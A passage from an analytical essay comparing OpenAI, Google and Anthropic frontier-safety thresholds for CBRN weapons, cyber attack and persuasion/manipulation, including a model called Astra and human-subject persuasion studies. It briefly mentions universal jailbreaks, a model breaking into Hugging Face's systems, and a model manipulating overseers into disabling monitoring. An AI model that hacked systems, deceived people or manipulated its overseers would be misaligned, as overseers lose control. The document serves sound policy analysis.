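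The kind of attacker a company expects also determines how well it protects the model from theft. For a model that reaches its CBRN CCL, Google recommends Security Level 2+, the second level of RAND's scale with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google argues that the theft of such a model could do great damage because some CBRN threats are hard to defend against, but that the people who would gain most from the model have few resources and probably couldn't steal it. For CB-1, Anthropic likewise asks the industry for precautions against opportunistic theft. For CB-2, it assumes a far better funded attacker and recommends security at about RAND's fourth level. Google has no separate threshold for such attackers, so its recommendation stays at 2+ even if the model could help with something entirely new.

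### Three baselines

How much uplift a test shows depends on the baseline, and the companies have chosen different ones.

Google's baseline is a world without generative AI. Google does not name a year, so today's scientific literature, websites and laboratory services all seem to be included. OpenAI fixes its baseline at 2021 and assumes unlimited access to the tools of that year. The first large language models existed by then, but ChatGPT had not been released. In CB-2, Anthropic gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of what a team would otherwise have. The public could use GPT-4 by then, so this baseline includes a capable assistant.

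The choice of baseline can change whether the same test results count as a warning sign, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a group of people completes 20% of a test without generative AI, 22% with the tools of 2021, 40% with the best models of 2023 and 60% with a new model. The new model's uplift is 40 percentage points on Google's baseline (no generative AI), 38 on OpenAI's (the tools of 2021) and 20 on Anthropic's (the models of 2023). If a company treated a doubling of the score as its warning sign, the new model would meet it on Google's baseline (a factor of 3) and OpenAI's (about 2.7), but not on Anthropic's (1.5).

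The comparison would be less direct in practice, because CB-2 concerns well-funded teams and OpenAI's baseline belongs to a threshold about novices. Also, no company reduces its threshold to a single ratio. But the example shows why "little uplift" in one company's report and "substantial uplift" in another's don't establish that the models differ.

Anthropic does not give a baseline for CB-1, though in version 2.0 it gave one for the earlier CBRN threshold. That baseline compared full access to the model with the online resources available in 2023, for people with funding, up to a year to spend and no specialised expertise at the start. The time allowed matters as much as the 2023 date, because someone with money and a year can learn a good deal from ordinary sources, so the model has less to add than it would for someone with a single afternoon. Anthropic kept the description of the attacker's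 background in CB-1 but dropped the rest, so it is unclear whether the 2023 comparison still applies.

Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that the comparison is "hard to make in practice". Testers can stop a control group from using chatbots, but they can't give it the internet as it was in 2021 or 2023, and search engines now produce AI-generated answers. A control group today will therefore only approximate any of the three baselines.

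A fixed baseline still has an important advantage over comparing each model with its predecessor. If each model is slightly more helpful than the last, no single step looks alarming, even when the total increase since 2021 is very large. Anthropic said it wanted to measure risk relative to the world of 2023 to see how much risk the current generations of models were creating. OpenAI and Google do take rival models into account, but later, when they decide whether their safeguards are sufficient.

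### Known and novel weapons

The main worry about known weapons is that many more people will be able to make them. Anthropic gave this reason for its CBRN threshold in 2024, adding that it saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve at the same rate. A novel weapon may cause a catastrophe even if only one attempt succeeds. OpenAI's two levels reflect the same distinction. High capabilities make existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, while Critical capabilities open a route with no ready precedent. OpenAI expects that society would have few safeguards against a novel agent of Class A severity.

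The two dangers call for different protection. When the danger comes from many unskilled users, the company mainly has to stop people from getting around the model's safeguards in bulk. In the change log for version 2.2, Anthropic explained that its CBRN threat at that level involved many people gaining access to an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was a likelier cause than theft. A universal jailbreak is a method of defeating the safeguards that works for nearly any request. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections fit this threat. They include separate classifier systems that screen for dangerous content, exemptions for trusted users, and payments to outsiders who report weaknesses. The danger of a novel weapon is different because one capable team with one working jailbreak could be enough to create it.

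Anthropic's higher thresholds have covered several kinds of attacker. In March 2025 it added one for models that could help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, covering all four weapon types. This is the only threshold any of the three companies is known to have written specifically for state programmes, and it suited nuclear weapons much better than a threshold about novices does. Eleven months later, in version 3.0, Anthropic replaced it with a threshold that covers only chemical and biological weapons and gives "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as its example of the attacker. State programmes now appear mainly in Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which mentions weapons development. That threshold is far higher, because a model must be able to do or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams, and Anthropic currently tests for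 it only in AI research.

In May 2026 Anthropic rewrote the threshold for novel weapons again. Until then, in the wording of version 3.1, a model crossed it if it could "significantly help" a team make and use weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The threshold included no baseline for judging that help. Under the present wording, a model crosses it if a well-resourced team can use the model for everything from designing the agent to deploying it, instead of having to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic suggests "hundreds" for that number. The team might, for example, have millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from leading programmes.

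The revision made the threshold harder to cross in one way and easier in another. Before May, Anthropic could have said that a model gave significant help if it halved the time an expert team needed for its work, even if it could not replace the team's leading scientist. Such a model does not meet the new description. A model that can replace the scientist, but only for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19, meets the new standard of harm. It would have fallen short of the old one, which required harm "far beyond" that of the pandemic.

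The new text is easier to apply because evaluators can check whether a model does what a particular kind of specialist does, whereas "significantly help" is open to many interpretations. But the threshold depends on Anthropic's belief that expertise is the main barrier. If the main barrier for some novel weapon were equipment or materials, a model that found a way around that barrier could be very dangerous without replacing any specialist.

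### Two constructed models

A hypothetical model gives people with basic technical training substantial help in making a radiological weapon, but no useful help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The example is artificial, but it isolates the effect of the category's boundary.

For Google, this model belongs in the CBRN category. It reaches the CCL if its help adds expected harm at a severe scale, and the Tracked Capability Level (TCL) if it creates a material risk of attacks that would be significant but not severe. In either case, Google must find the remaining risk acceptable before it releases the model. At the CCL, it must also write a safety case. The level depends on where Google draws the line between significant and severe, which it has not published.

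At OpenAI, the model fits the description of the Research Category on nuclear and radiological weapons, which has no High or Critical level. The framework lists a "potential response" of heightening safeguards and considering further action in consultation with the US government. OpenAI might well do that, and the model's refusals should block many of the dangerous requests. But the model's results in biology and chemistry would be unremarkable, and OpenAI could correctly report that it was below High in the Tracked Category for those fields.

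Anthropic currently has no threshold that this model would cross. It may discuss threats beyond those in its table in its Risk Reports, but it doesn't have to include this one. Under version 2.0, the same model would have crossed the CBRN threshold and needed ASL-3 safeguards both for release and against theft.

In one hypothetical case, a model helps people with basic technical training and little money make a known chemical weapon. Their attacks would probably kill dozens of people, and they still could not carry out larger ones. The assumption here is that Google would call this significant but not severe.

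Google introduced its TCL for this kind of case. The model reaches the TCL if the risk of such attacks is material. Google would not need a safety case to release the model.

OpenAI's texts differ on whether a model reaches the High threshold if it helps a novice carry out a biological or chemical attack that kills dozens of people. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, with no minimum number of casualties, so this model would qualify. But OpenAI limits the whole framework to severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI's system card for a product that can carry out tasks on a computer, describes the High threshold as meaningfully helping a novice "to create severe biological harm", which would exclude an attack that kills dozens.

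OpenAI says the High threshold is meant to address the risk that terror attacks will become more likely and more frequent, but it does not say whether the harm has to come from one event. A hundred small attacks could together kill thousands of people. OpenAI also uses biological tests as its indicators for the whole category, so it might never discover that this model was so helpful with chemistry.

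Under Anthropic's policy, the model stays below CB-1 because the weapon must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages", and Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for far larger harms. Version 3.0 dropped two of the four weapon types and added this condition, raising the level of harm required for the other two. The public wording of version 2.0 required only significant help with a CBRN weapon, which this model would have provided. It is hard to judge from outside how much the new condition changed in practice. In 2024 Anthropic wrote that it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold and kept a list of particular capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards. It considered the list sensitive and planned to share it only with bodies such as government AI safety institutes.

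## Cyber attack

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all set thresholds for biological weapons, but only OpenAI and Google set them for cyber attack. The four thresholds in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy concern known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Hacking skill, even beyond that of any human, would cross a threshold only if it also made the model dangerous in one of those ways.

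### How cyber attack left Anthropic's policy

The wording of the broad misuse threshold in version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) could have included a model that made a catastrophic cyber attack much easier. In version 2.0, Anthropic narrowed the threshold to CBRN weapons and put cyber attack on a separate list. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an outside commentary on version 2.0, Anthropic wrote that "Cyber Operations" capabilities "require significant investigation".

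Version 2.2, of May 2025, has the same entry, the only one on its list. Anthropic defined it as the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". The company promised to consult cyber experts, test models before or after release, and record notable results alongside its reports on the other capabilities. It hoped to publish updates about every six months. It said it would consider giving customers different levels of access or releasing a model in phases.

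Anthropic did not set a threshold at that point because it did not yet know where the threshold should lie or which safeguards should follow. It also thought stronger safeguards might turn out to be unnecessary, for example because defenders could use the same capabilities. It had no such hope for CBRN weapons. Whether it expected defences to keep up therefore explains much of the difference in how it treated the two risks.

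Both were reasons for waiting. Anthropic said it aimed to work out the cyber threshold and its safeguards in a future version of the policy. In the next version, 3.0, in February 2026, it dropped the entry without setting a threshold or explaining why. It does not mention cyber attack in its change-log entries for the four versions since. Anthropic may have decided that cyber attacks rarely amount to the existential threats and global destabilisation that it calls catastrophic, or it may have become more confident in defenders.

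Anthropic can still publish cyber results in a system card or a Risk Report, but Version 3.4 does not require it to and sets no level for judging the results. Since Anthropic must explain in each Risk Report how it chose the threats, readers should at least be able to find out why it included or omitted cyber attack. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, starts with misalignment in high-stakes settings, and its safeguards there include isolating models during training and testing. A model that broke out and attacked other systems on its own initiative would presumably count as a misalignment problem, but the table has no row for a criminal who uses the model to attack a hospital.

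The missing row may also affect which safeguards Anthropic works on. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company met a goal to find jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) at least as well as all the participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic had set the goal partly to stay ahead of state-sponsored teams, which are at least as likely to want help with hacking as with biology. But it limited the goal to the classifiers that screen for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic may have safeguards against cyber misuse, but this public goal did not include them.

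### What OpenAI and Google count

OpenAI has a High and a Critical threshold for cyber attack, while Google has a single CCL. The table lists the alternative conditions in OpenAI's thresholds separately. A "hardened" target is well protected, and an exploit is a working method of taking advantage of a security flaw.

| Threshold | Kind of target | Degree of automation | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, whole attacks | Reasonably hardened | Model automates the attack from start to finish | Many more attacks of existing kinds |
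| OpenAI High, security flaws | Any with flaws that matter in practice | Model automates finding and exploiting the flaws | Many more attacks of existing kinds |
| OpenAI Critical, security flaws | Many hardened critical systems in the real world | Model works without human intervention | Possible catastrophe, for instance through military or industrial systems |
| OpenAI Critical, new strategies | Hardened | Model needs only a high-level goal | Possible catastrophe, for instance through military or industrial systems |
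| Google CCL | Not specified | Not specified | "Additional expected harm at severe scale" |

OpenAI's thresholds depend mainly on what a model can do by itself and how well protected its targets are. The harm column gives OpenAI's reasons for the thresholds, but evaluators don't have to show that the harm would follow. At High, OpenAI worries that a model could remove whatever now limits the number of attacks, such as a shortage of skilled attackers, and so upset the balance between attack and defence. At Critical, it worries about attacks that nobody has seen before, which it considers the most serious because they are rare and hard to predict. These would use "zero-days", flaws that the software's maker does not know about and so has not fixed.

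Google counts only the harm that a model's help would add. A model could reach the CCL by assisting a skilled team, without automating anything from start to finish. Google also doesn't specify a type of target, so thousands of attacks on small firms might count as much as one attack on a power grid if the expected harm were the same.

These choices affect how easily anyone can check the result. An exploit either works on a test system or it doesn't, so OpenAI's evaluators can observe much of what its thresholds describe, although they still have to decide what counts as "many" systems or as "hardened". To apply its CCL, Google must also estimate how many people would misuse the model, whom they would attack, and how quickly the victims would recover. These estimates address what people fear about cyber attacks more directly, but they require far more guesswork.

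Google's wording is also ambiguous. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model raises the yearly chance of an attack causing $200 billion in damage from 1% to 2%, which adds $2 billion a year to the expected damage. The model may well reach the CCL if "severe scale" describes the attack, but $2 billion may be far too little if it describes the increase in expected damage. Google has not published a figure for "severe", so outsiders can't settle the question from the size of the increase.

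### Google's earlier levels for autonomy and uplift

Google DeepMind previously had two much more specific cyber thresholds. One of them, the "cyber autonomy" level in version 2.0 of its framework (Google DeepMind, 2025), covered models that could drastically cut the cost of complete attacks on organisations with limited security, for example by fully automating them. Individuals with little expertise could already carry out such attacks, so the concern was that the attacks would become cheap enough to launch on a large scale.

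A model reached Google's "cyber uplift" level if it helped enough to cut the overall cost or resources of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. Google was thinking of fairly well-resourced attackers who could then strike critical businesses, national governments and critical infrastructure more often.

The current CCL is still called "cyber uplift level 1", but it no longer mentions a tenfold reduction in cost, and there is no separate autonomy level. Google does not list this merger among the changes in version 3.1, so it most likely came with version 3.0, in September 2025.

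A model that lets criminals attack poorly protected organisations very cheaply, but doesn't help them against strong defences, would have reached the autonomy level in version 2.0. Under version 3.1, it reaches the CCL only if Google expects the attacks together to cause severe harm. If Google expects significant but not severe harm, no cyber threshold applies, because Google has not set a TCL (its lower kind of threshold) for cyber. Google says it may add TCLs for other risks later.

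The merger is useful because automation and assistance are hard to separate in practice. A model may do nine tenths of an attack by itself and need a person for the rest, and it would be odd for it to miss both thresholds because it fit neither description exactly. But Google could have kept the tenfold cost reduction as one sign that a model had reached the merged level. A cost reduction is hard to estimate, but probably easier to estimate than the total harm a model would add.

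### GPT-6 Astra at Critical

In August 2026, OpenAI announced a provisional finding that Astra might be Critical in cyber. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI was following the approach it had taken in 2025, when its models began to show advanced abilities in biology. During Astra's development, OpenAI began to introduce controls including isolated test environments, limits on the model's access to networks and tools, and stronger encryption of its weights, the files that would let a thief run it. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Astra's delay may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing down a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

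OpenAI made the designation final on 1 September, after further evaluations. OpenAI says in its announcement that Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and develop exploits for them "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step".

This summary corresponds to the Critical threshold's condition on security flaws but is looser. The framework requires exploits "of all severity levels", real-world critical systems, and no human intervention. A person who chooses the target, steps in when the model gets stuck and checks the result has intervened, even without guiding each step. OpenAI concludes that Astra meets the threshold itself, so it may just have put the definition in plainer words for the public.

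The designation is a judgement about what Astra can do before OpenAI limits access and adds safeguards, so it does not describe the version that most customers get. OpenAI did not predict that anyone would cause a catastrophe with Astra or estimate the damage if someone tried.

The main change for customers was who could use the most dangerous abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI would soon release the model but reserve its most advanced cyber features for a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reported that these "alpha testers" would have full access and that OpenAI wanted to help companies prevent attacks without helping attackers. OpenAI designed its safeguards to protect against malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself.

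OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the restricted features. According to Fortune, it considers defensive cybersecurity sales a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. A Critical rating affects who can buy the capability and which safeguards OpenAI must have in place first, but OpenAI can still sell it, as it did in November when it released GPT-6 Cyber to vetted customers. That may be the right policy if vetted defenders gain more than attackers do, but OpenAI both decides which customers are trustworthy enough and earns money from each one it accepts.

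Google and Anthropic could not reach an equivalent verdict on a model of their own, even if it performed exactly as Astra did. Google could report that the model had reached its cyber CCL, but a much less autonomous model might reach the same level by assisting skilled attackers. Google has no higher cyber level, so its report would not show which kind of model it had tested. At this CCL, Google requires adequate security for the model's weights during further development and for release, but it requires safeguards on the model's use only for release outside the company. OpenAI requires safeguards for a Critical model during development too, whether or not it plans to release the model.

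Anthropic could publish the same test results, but it has no cyber threshold to compare them with. It might classify the model under misalignment if people relied on it heavily and gave it wide access to sensitive systems, or under automated research if it was good enough at AI research. Neither classification would be a finding about cyber attack. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has designated Critical in cyber. The other two companies have made no similar announcement, but that is not evidence that OpenAI has the most dangerous model.

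### Is cyber harm catastrophic enough to track?

The companies disagree about cyber attack partly because they define disaster differently. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage, even if nobody dies. An attack that shut down banks and factories for weeks could meet it. Under Anthropic's definition, the same attack would probably count as catastrophic only if it fundamentally destabilised global systems. Anthropic could leave cyber attack out of its table for that reason without disputing OpenAI's claims about what models can do.

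One could object that most cyber attacks fall far short of severe harm, even as OpenAI defines it, and that people recover from them. A company can restore its data and rebuild its computers, which is not possible with a biological virus that is already spreading. The objection applies most strongly to OpenAI's High threshold because that threshold concerns kinds of attacks that already happen. OpenAI answers that the concern is scale. If each attack costs $1 billion, ten a year are a serious problem. Three hundred a year would reach the level OpenAI calls severe if their costs are added together, though its definition doesn't specify whether they should be.

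Cyber attack fits OpenAI's five criteria for a Tracked Category reasonably well. It is probably easier to measure than biological risk, because evaluators can let a model attack a test system and see whether it succeeds, but they can't ask volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen. Ordinary attacks less easily meet the criterion that a harm must be net new, though OpenAI accepts a new scale or a much lower cost as new. A sudden failure of industrial systems meets the criterion of instantaneous or irremediable harm even if engineers can repair the systems later, while slow theft of commercial secrets fits that criterion less well.

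Another argument for a cyber threshold is that cyber capability affects the other categories. OpenAI's description of the Critical risk includes attacks on its own infrastructure. A model that could break into an AI company might help someone steal a different model that is dangerous in biology. Anthropic asks the industry to protect some models at about RAND's fourth security level, which becomes harder as attackers get better hacking tools. Even a company that cares only about the largest catastrophes therefore has a reason to measure cyber capability.

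A more capable model might reduce the total harm from cyber attacks, because companies can use the same models as attackers to find and fix flaws in their own software. But a fix protects only those who install it. A hospital that runs old equipment may remain exposed for years after the manufacturer has repaired the flaw. Whether attackers or defenders gain more is likely to depend on who gets the model first and how quickly they act on what they find.

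OpenAI's limits on Astra make sense on this view, because they give selected partners time to use the model before others have anything like it. Anthropic proposed to look at the same approach in version 2.2 of its policy, through tiered access and phased release for cyber-capable models. If defenders need a head start, a developer has to know when its model is dangerous enough to require one, and a threshold is a way to decide that in advance. The argument from adaptation is therefore a reason to choose safeguards that favour defenders, and perhaps to relax them once defences have improved, but it is a weak reason to have no threshold.

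Google uses the argument in roughly this limited way. It has a cyber threshold, but it cites automated defence and social adaptation as reasons not to protect a model that reaches it against theft by the strongest attackers. It recommends Security Level 2+, while conceding that well-resourced states might want the model. It recommends the same level for CBRN, but there its reason is that the likely thieves are weak. If cyber defences improve slowly, Security Level 2+ could prove too low for models that reach the cyber threshold.

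The events of 2026 are better evidence about capability than about harm. OpenAI's evaluations of Astra indicate that a model can do much of what the company's Critical threshold describes. An unreleased OpenAI model also broke into Hugging Face's systems, which shows that a model can carry out an intrusion outside a test. Neither is much evidence that cyber attacks could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and none of the three frameworks contains an estimate of how likely that is. Someone could accept all of the year's results and still doubt that cyber harm reaches catastrophic scale. But the same is true of biological weapons, and all three companies set thresholds for those without waiting for a catastrophe.

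On balance, the case for a cyber threshold seems stronger, mainly because the capability is measurable and defenders may have little time to prepare. It is less certain how much a threshold changes in practice. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay its newest model by six weeks. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company wanted to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Anthropic did this without having a cyber threshold. In August, OpenAI paused only part of its work on Astra, although it has a cyber threshold and a written rule to halt development at Critical.

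Anthropic's delay was voluntary, however, and its policy contains no cyber standard the model must meet before release. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Outsiders have no published threshold for cyber capability, or for protection against it, to judge whether that progress is enough.

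## Persuasion and harmful manipulation

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of risk categories. That September, Google added harmful manipulation as a category with its own critical capability level (CCL). Anthropic listed persuasion as a subject for study for a time, but it has never set a threshold for persuasion or harmful manipulation.

A model could cheaply change the minds of large numbers of people on behalf of whoever controls it. A campaign might use it to swing an election, or a fraudster might use it to hold thousands of convincing conversations at once. Few people now doubt that models can persuade, but there is disagreement about whether the harm belongs on the same list of frontier risks as biological weapons.

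### OpenAI's four levels and what replaced them

In the 2023 beta of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI ranked models by the kind of human persuasion they could match. It argued that strong persuasion is rare because it usually takes a lot of human effort, such as a one-to-one conversation with a campaigner or a highly polished podcast. OpenAI said a model could produce anything up to its own level of persuasiveness with almost no human effort.

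| Level | What the model's content can match | OpenAI's concern |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Negligible, since such articles are already common |
| Medium | Typical human writing, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | A large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce for campaigns and scams |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections |
| Critical | No human equivalent: it convinces almost anyone to act against their natural interest | A weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

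OpenAI could release a model only if safeguards kept its risk at medium or below, so persuasion alone could in principle have blocked a release. But the levels were very unevenly spaced. A randomly chosen person is far less persuasive than someone who can influence a whole country, and OpenAI's definition included no test for the latter.

In version 2, OpenAI did not say which of its five criteria persuasion failed to meet. Its definition of harm had barely changed since the beta, which included persuasion and defined catastrophic risk as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or the severe harm or death of many people. The new criteria must therefore account for most of the change in how OpenAI treated persuasion.

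OpenAI moved the risk to its other policies. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, prohibits the use of its products to manipulate political views. When it announced version 2, OpenAI also pointed to its limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and to its investigations of misuse, including covert influence operations. It argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It sits on the steering committee of C2PA, an industry body that sets standards for recording where content came from, and has supported legislation in Florida and California on the origin of AI content.

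These measures mainly address how people use a model, whereas the old category covered how persuasive the model was. OpenAI says it still studies persuasive capabilities, but its framework no longer has a level of persuasiveness at which it would hold a model back.

### Argument, manipulation and deceived overseers

Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* described Google's new category as one for "persuasiveness" and noted that OpenAI had removed its own persuasiveness category earlier that year. But Google's category is narrower than OpenAI's was.

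The distinction comes from research at Google DeepMind. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses "persuasion" for any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion gives people facts and sound reasons that they are free to weigh. Manipulation bypasses their ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias, misrepresenting information or creating false urgency. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs.

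A model might also manipulate the people who are supposed to supervise it, even without a malicious user or a large audience. A model that persuaded one engineer to switch off a monitoring system might do more damage than one that changed thousands of votes.

| Framework | Persuading by argument | Manipulating by deception or pressure | Manipulating its own overseers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI beta | Persuasion category | Persuasion category | Partly, through deception tests in the persuasion category |
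| OpenAI 2 | Outside the framework | Outside, except for social engineering | Studied only |
| Google 3.1 | No threshold | Harmful manipulation CCL | TCL for stealth and situational awareness |
| Anthropic 3.4 | No threshold | No threshold | Misalignment threshold |

In the beta, OpenAI rated how well a model could persuade people, regardless of the methods it used. The persuasion category also included tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving away access or information). In version 2, OpenAI moved social engineering to its Research Category for long-range autonomy, and deceiving overseers to its Research Category for undermining safeguards.

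Under the definitions used by Akbulut and colleagues, a model that persuaded people through honest argument would not reach Google's CCL, however large the effect. That seems right for a company that wants to prevent manipulation, but the persuasion experiments suggest that honest argument and manipulation are hard to distinguish in practice.

### Google's threshold, phrase by phrase

Flynn, King and Dragan announced the category in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) and said that it built on Google's research into how generative AI manipulates people. Google labelled the threshold exploratory in version 3.0 and kept the label and the threshold's wording in version 3.1.

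A model reaches the CCL if its manipulative capabilities enable it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior". "Systematically" presumably excludes a model that succeeds only occasionally, with unusually receptive people. "Substantially" refers to the size of the change, for which Google gives no figure. A ten-point shift on a hundred-point scale may change the vote of someone at 45 but not of someone at 80. The change must affect both beliefs and behaviour, so a model that only changes what people tell a survey does not reach the CCL.

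The change has to occur in "identified high stakes contexts", so persuading people to switch toothpaste doesn't count. Google's framework does not list these contexts, though its researchers have tested public policy, finance and health. The change also has to happen "over the course of interactions with the model". This seems to exclude mass-produced AI-written articles, even if they did great damage, whereas OpenAI's old category covered both conversations and static content.

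Finally, the change must reasonably result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google uses the same phrase, with the same baseline, in its other misuse thresholds. This harm is even harder to estimate than harm from cyber attacks, because it depends on what many people decide to do after they change their minds. Google would have to estimate how many people a malicious user could reach, how long the effect would last, and what damage would follow. The word "reasonably" suggests that Google would accept a plausible link without proof.

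Google recommends Security Level 2+ protection against theft, the same as for its other misuse thresholds. It raised this from Level 2 in version 3.1. It argues against more costly protection because the harm would develop more slowly and society could defend itself. Google has set no TCL for harmful manipulation or cyber attack.

### What Google's experiments measured

When Google added the category, a representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests, including studies with human participants. Akbulut and colleagues describe nine such studies of Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India.

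Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read information cards, and the rest exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model, which had a hidden goal of moving their view in one direction. The researchers told the model to use specific manipulative techniques in half of the chat groups, while in the others they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. The cards also favoured one side, so the studies compared a one-sided chatbot with one-sided written information.

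Afterwards, participants gave their view again and had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or investing their bonus payment. The researchers counted people who became more convinced of their existing view separately from those who changed sides.

| Subject | Where the model did better than the cards | Effect of telling it to manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both kinds of belief change, and signing petitions | No significant difference |
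| Finance | Both kinds of belief change, and investing bonus money | More people became more convinced; otherwise no significant difference |
| Health | People changing sides, but only when told to manipulate | More people changed sides |

In the health studies, the model without manipulation instructions was less likely than the cards to make people more convinced of their view. Neither version significantly affected what participants did, such as whether they gave up part of their bonus for a trial of a food supplement.

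The researchers also had an AI model check the policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques. It found at least one in 30.3% of the chatbot's responses when the chatbot was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was not, but the difference in persuasion was not significant. Manipulation may add little to one-sided argument on these subjects, or the studies may have missed a small effect. Either way, counting manipulative techniques in a model's responses is a poor substitute for measuring their effect on people.

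The studies show that Gemini 3 Pro could change beliefs and some behaviour in high-stakes subjects, which matches part of the wording of Google's critical capability level (CCL). But the researchers could not tell how much of the change came from manipulation rather than ordinary argument, so they call their measure "persuasive efficacy". This makes it harder to judge whether the model meets the CCL.

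The researchers also kept the stakes low because it would be unethical to cause participants real harm. People risked a few dollars on invented investment funds and food supplements. The researchers suggest that small harms to individuals could add up to a large harm to society, which is plausible, but they did not test it. Participants in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test in one country may not reliably predict the effect elsewhere.

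### AI against expert persuaders

Google's studies do not show how the model compares with a skilled person. In June 2026, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), Oxford and other universities published a direct comparison, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). It reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. The researchers later added a follow-up survey.

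In the first three experiments, people discussed one of ten British policy questions by text, usually for about 14 minutes, without being told whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the questions, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how much people's agreement changed, on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

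| Human persuaders | Change they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

Forty-three of the debaters were coached by practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place. After coaching, the AI's lead over the debaters, measured within each experiment, fell from 6.0 points to 4.1, but the debaters' own improvement was not statistically significant.

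The AI stopped being more persuasive than the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to replies of human length at human speed. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, whereas debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. With these limits, it also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were barely more likely to suspect their partner of making things up when more of the claims were false.

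Argument and manipulation are hard to tell apart in this case. The researchers had told the models to persuade by giving information, which sounds like rational persuasion, but some of the claims were false, and a person who faces dozens of claims in 15 minutes cannot check them.

In the fourth experiment, the AI competed with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The AI increased donations by about 21 pence per person, compared with about 7 pence for the canvassers.

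The effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, they found no lasting effect from either the AI or the humans.

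On OpenAI's old scale, these models are clearly above Medium, since they were more persuasive than randomly chosen people in conversation. It is much less clear that they reach High, because nobody compared them with a person who can change opinion across a country. They are far below Critical, which requires the ability to persuade "almost anyone", even against their own interests. Of the people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% in the human groups, and the policies were not chosen to go against people's interests.

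The experiments also give little idea of how much harm such a model could do outside a study. A campaign that wanted a 14-minute conversation with each of a million voters would need about 233,000 hours of their time. Canvassers would cost about £33 million at the £140 an hour that the researchers paid. A model removes most of that cost, but voters still have to give up their time, and the researchers paid their participants to do so.

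### Does persuasion belong among severe risks?

A prediction by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gives some support to critics of the removal, such as the blogger thezvi. According to The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*, Altman expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence. If he was right, companies should test for persuasion early.

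The best reply is that the risk is real but slow and diffuse, and that other policies can handle it better. The follow-up results support the first part, since most of the effect disappeared within months. Google also accepts that the harm would be slow and that society could respond, but it treats this as a reason for less costly security and keeps the category.

Slow harm may also fail OpenAI's fifth criterion, which requires harm to be instantaneous or irremediable. But some decisions are hard to reverse even if people later change their minds. An effect lasting two weeks is long enough to decide an election, and the result stands for years. The criterion is therefore a better reason to exclude gradual changes in public opinion than to exclude manipulation just before a vote or a large financial decision.

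The second part of the reply is also only partly convincing. Investigators who find an influence operation can close its accounts, which addresses actual misuse more directly than a capability test does. But OpenAI's rules for customers do not bind someone who steals the model. They also do little to address the danger, raised by Hackenburg and colleagues, that the companies themselves could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Google's category also omits this danger, because it covers only misuse by others.

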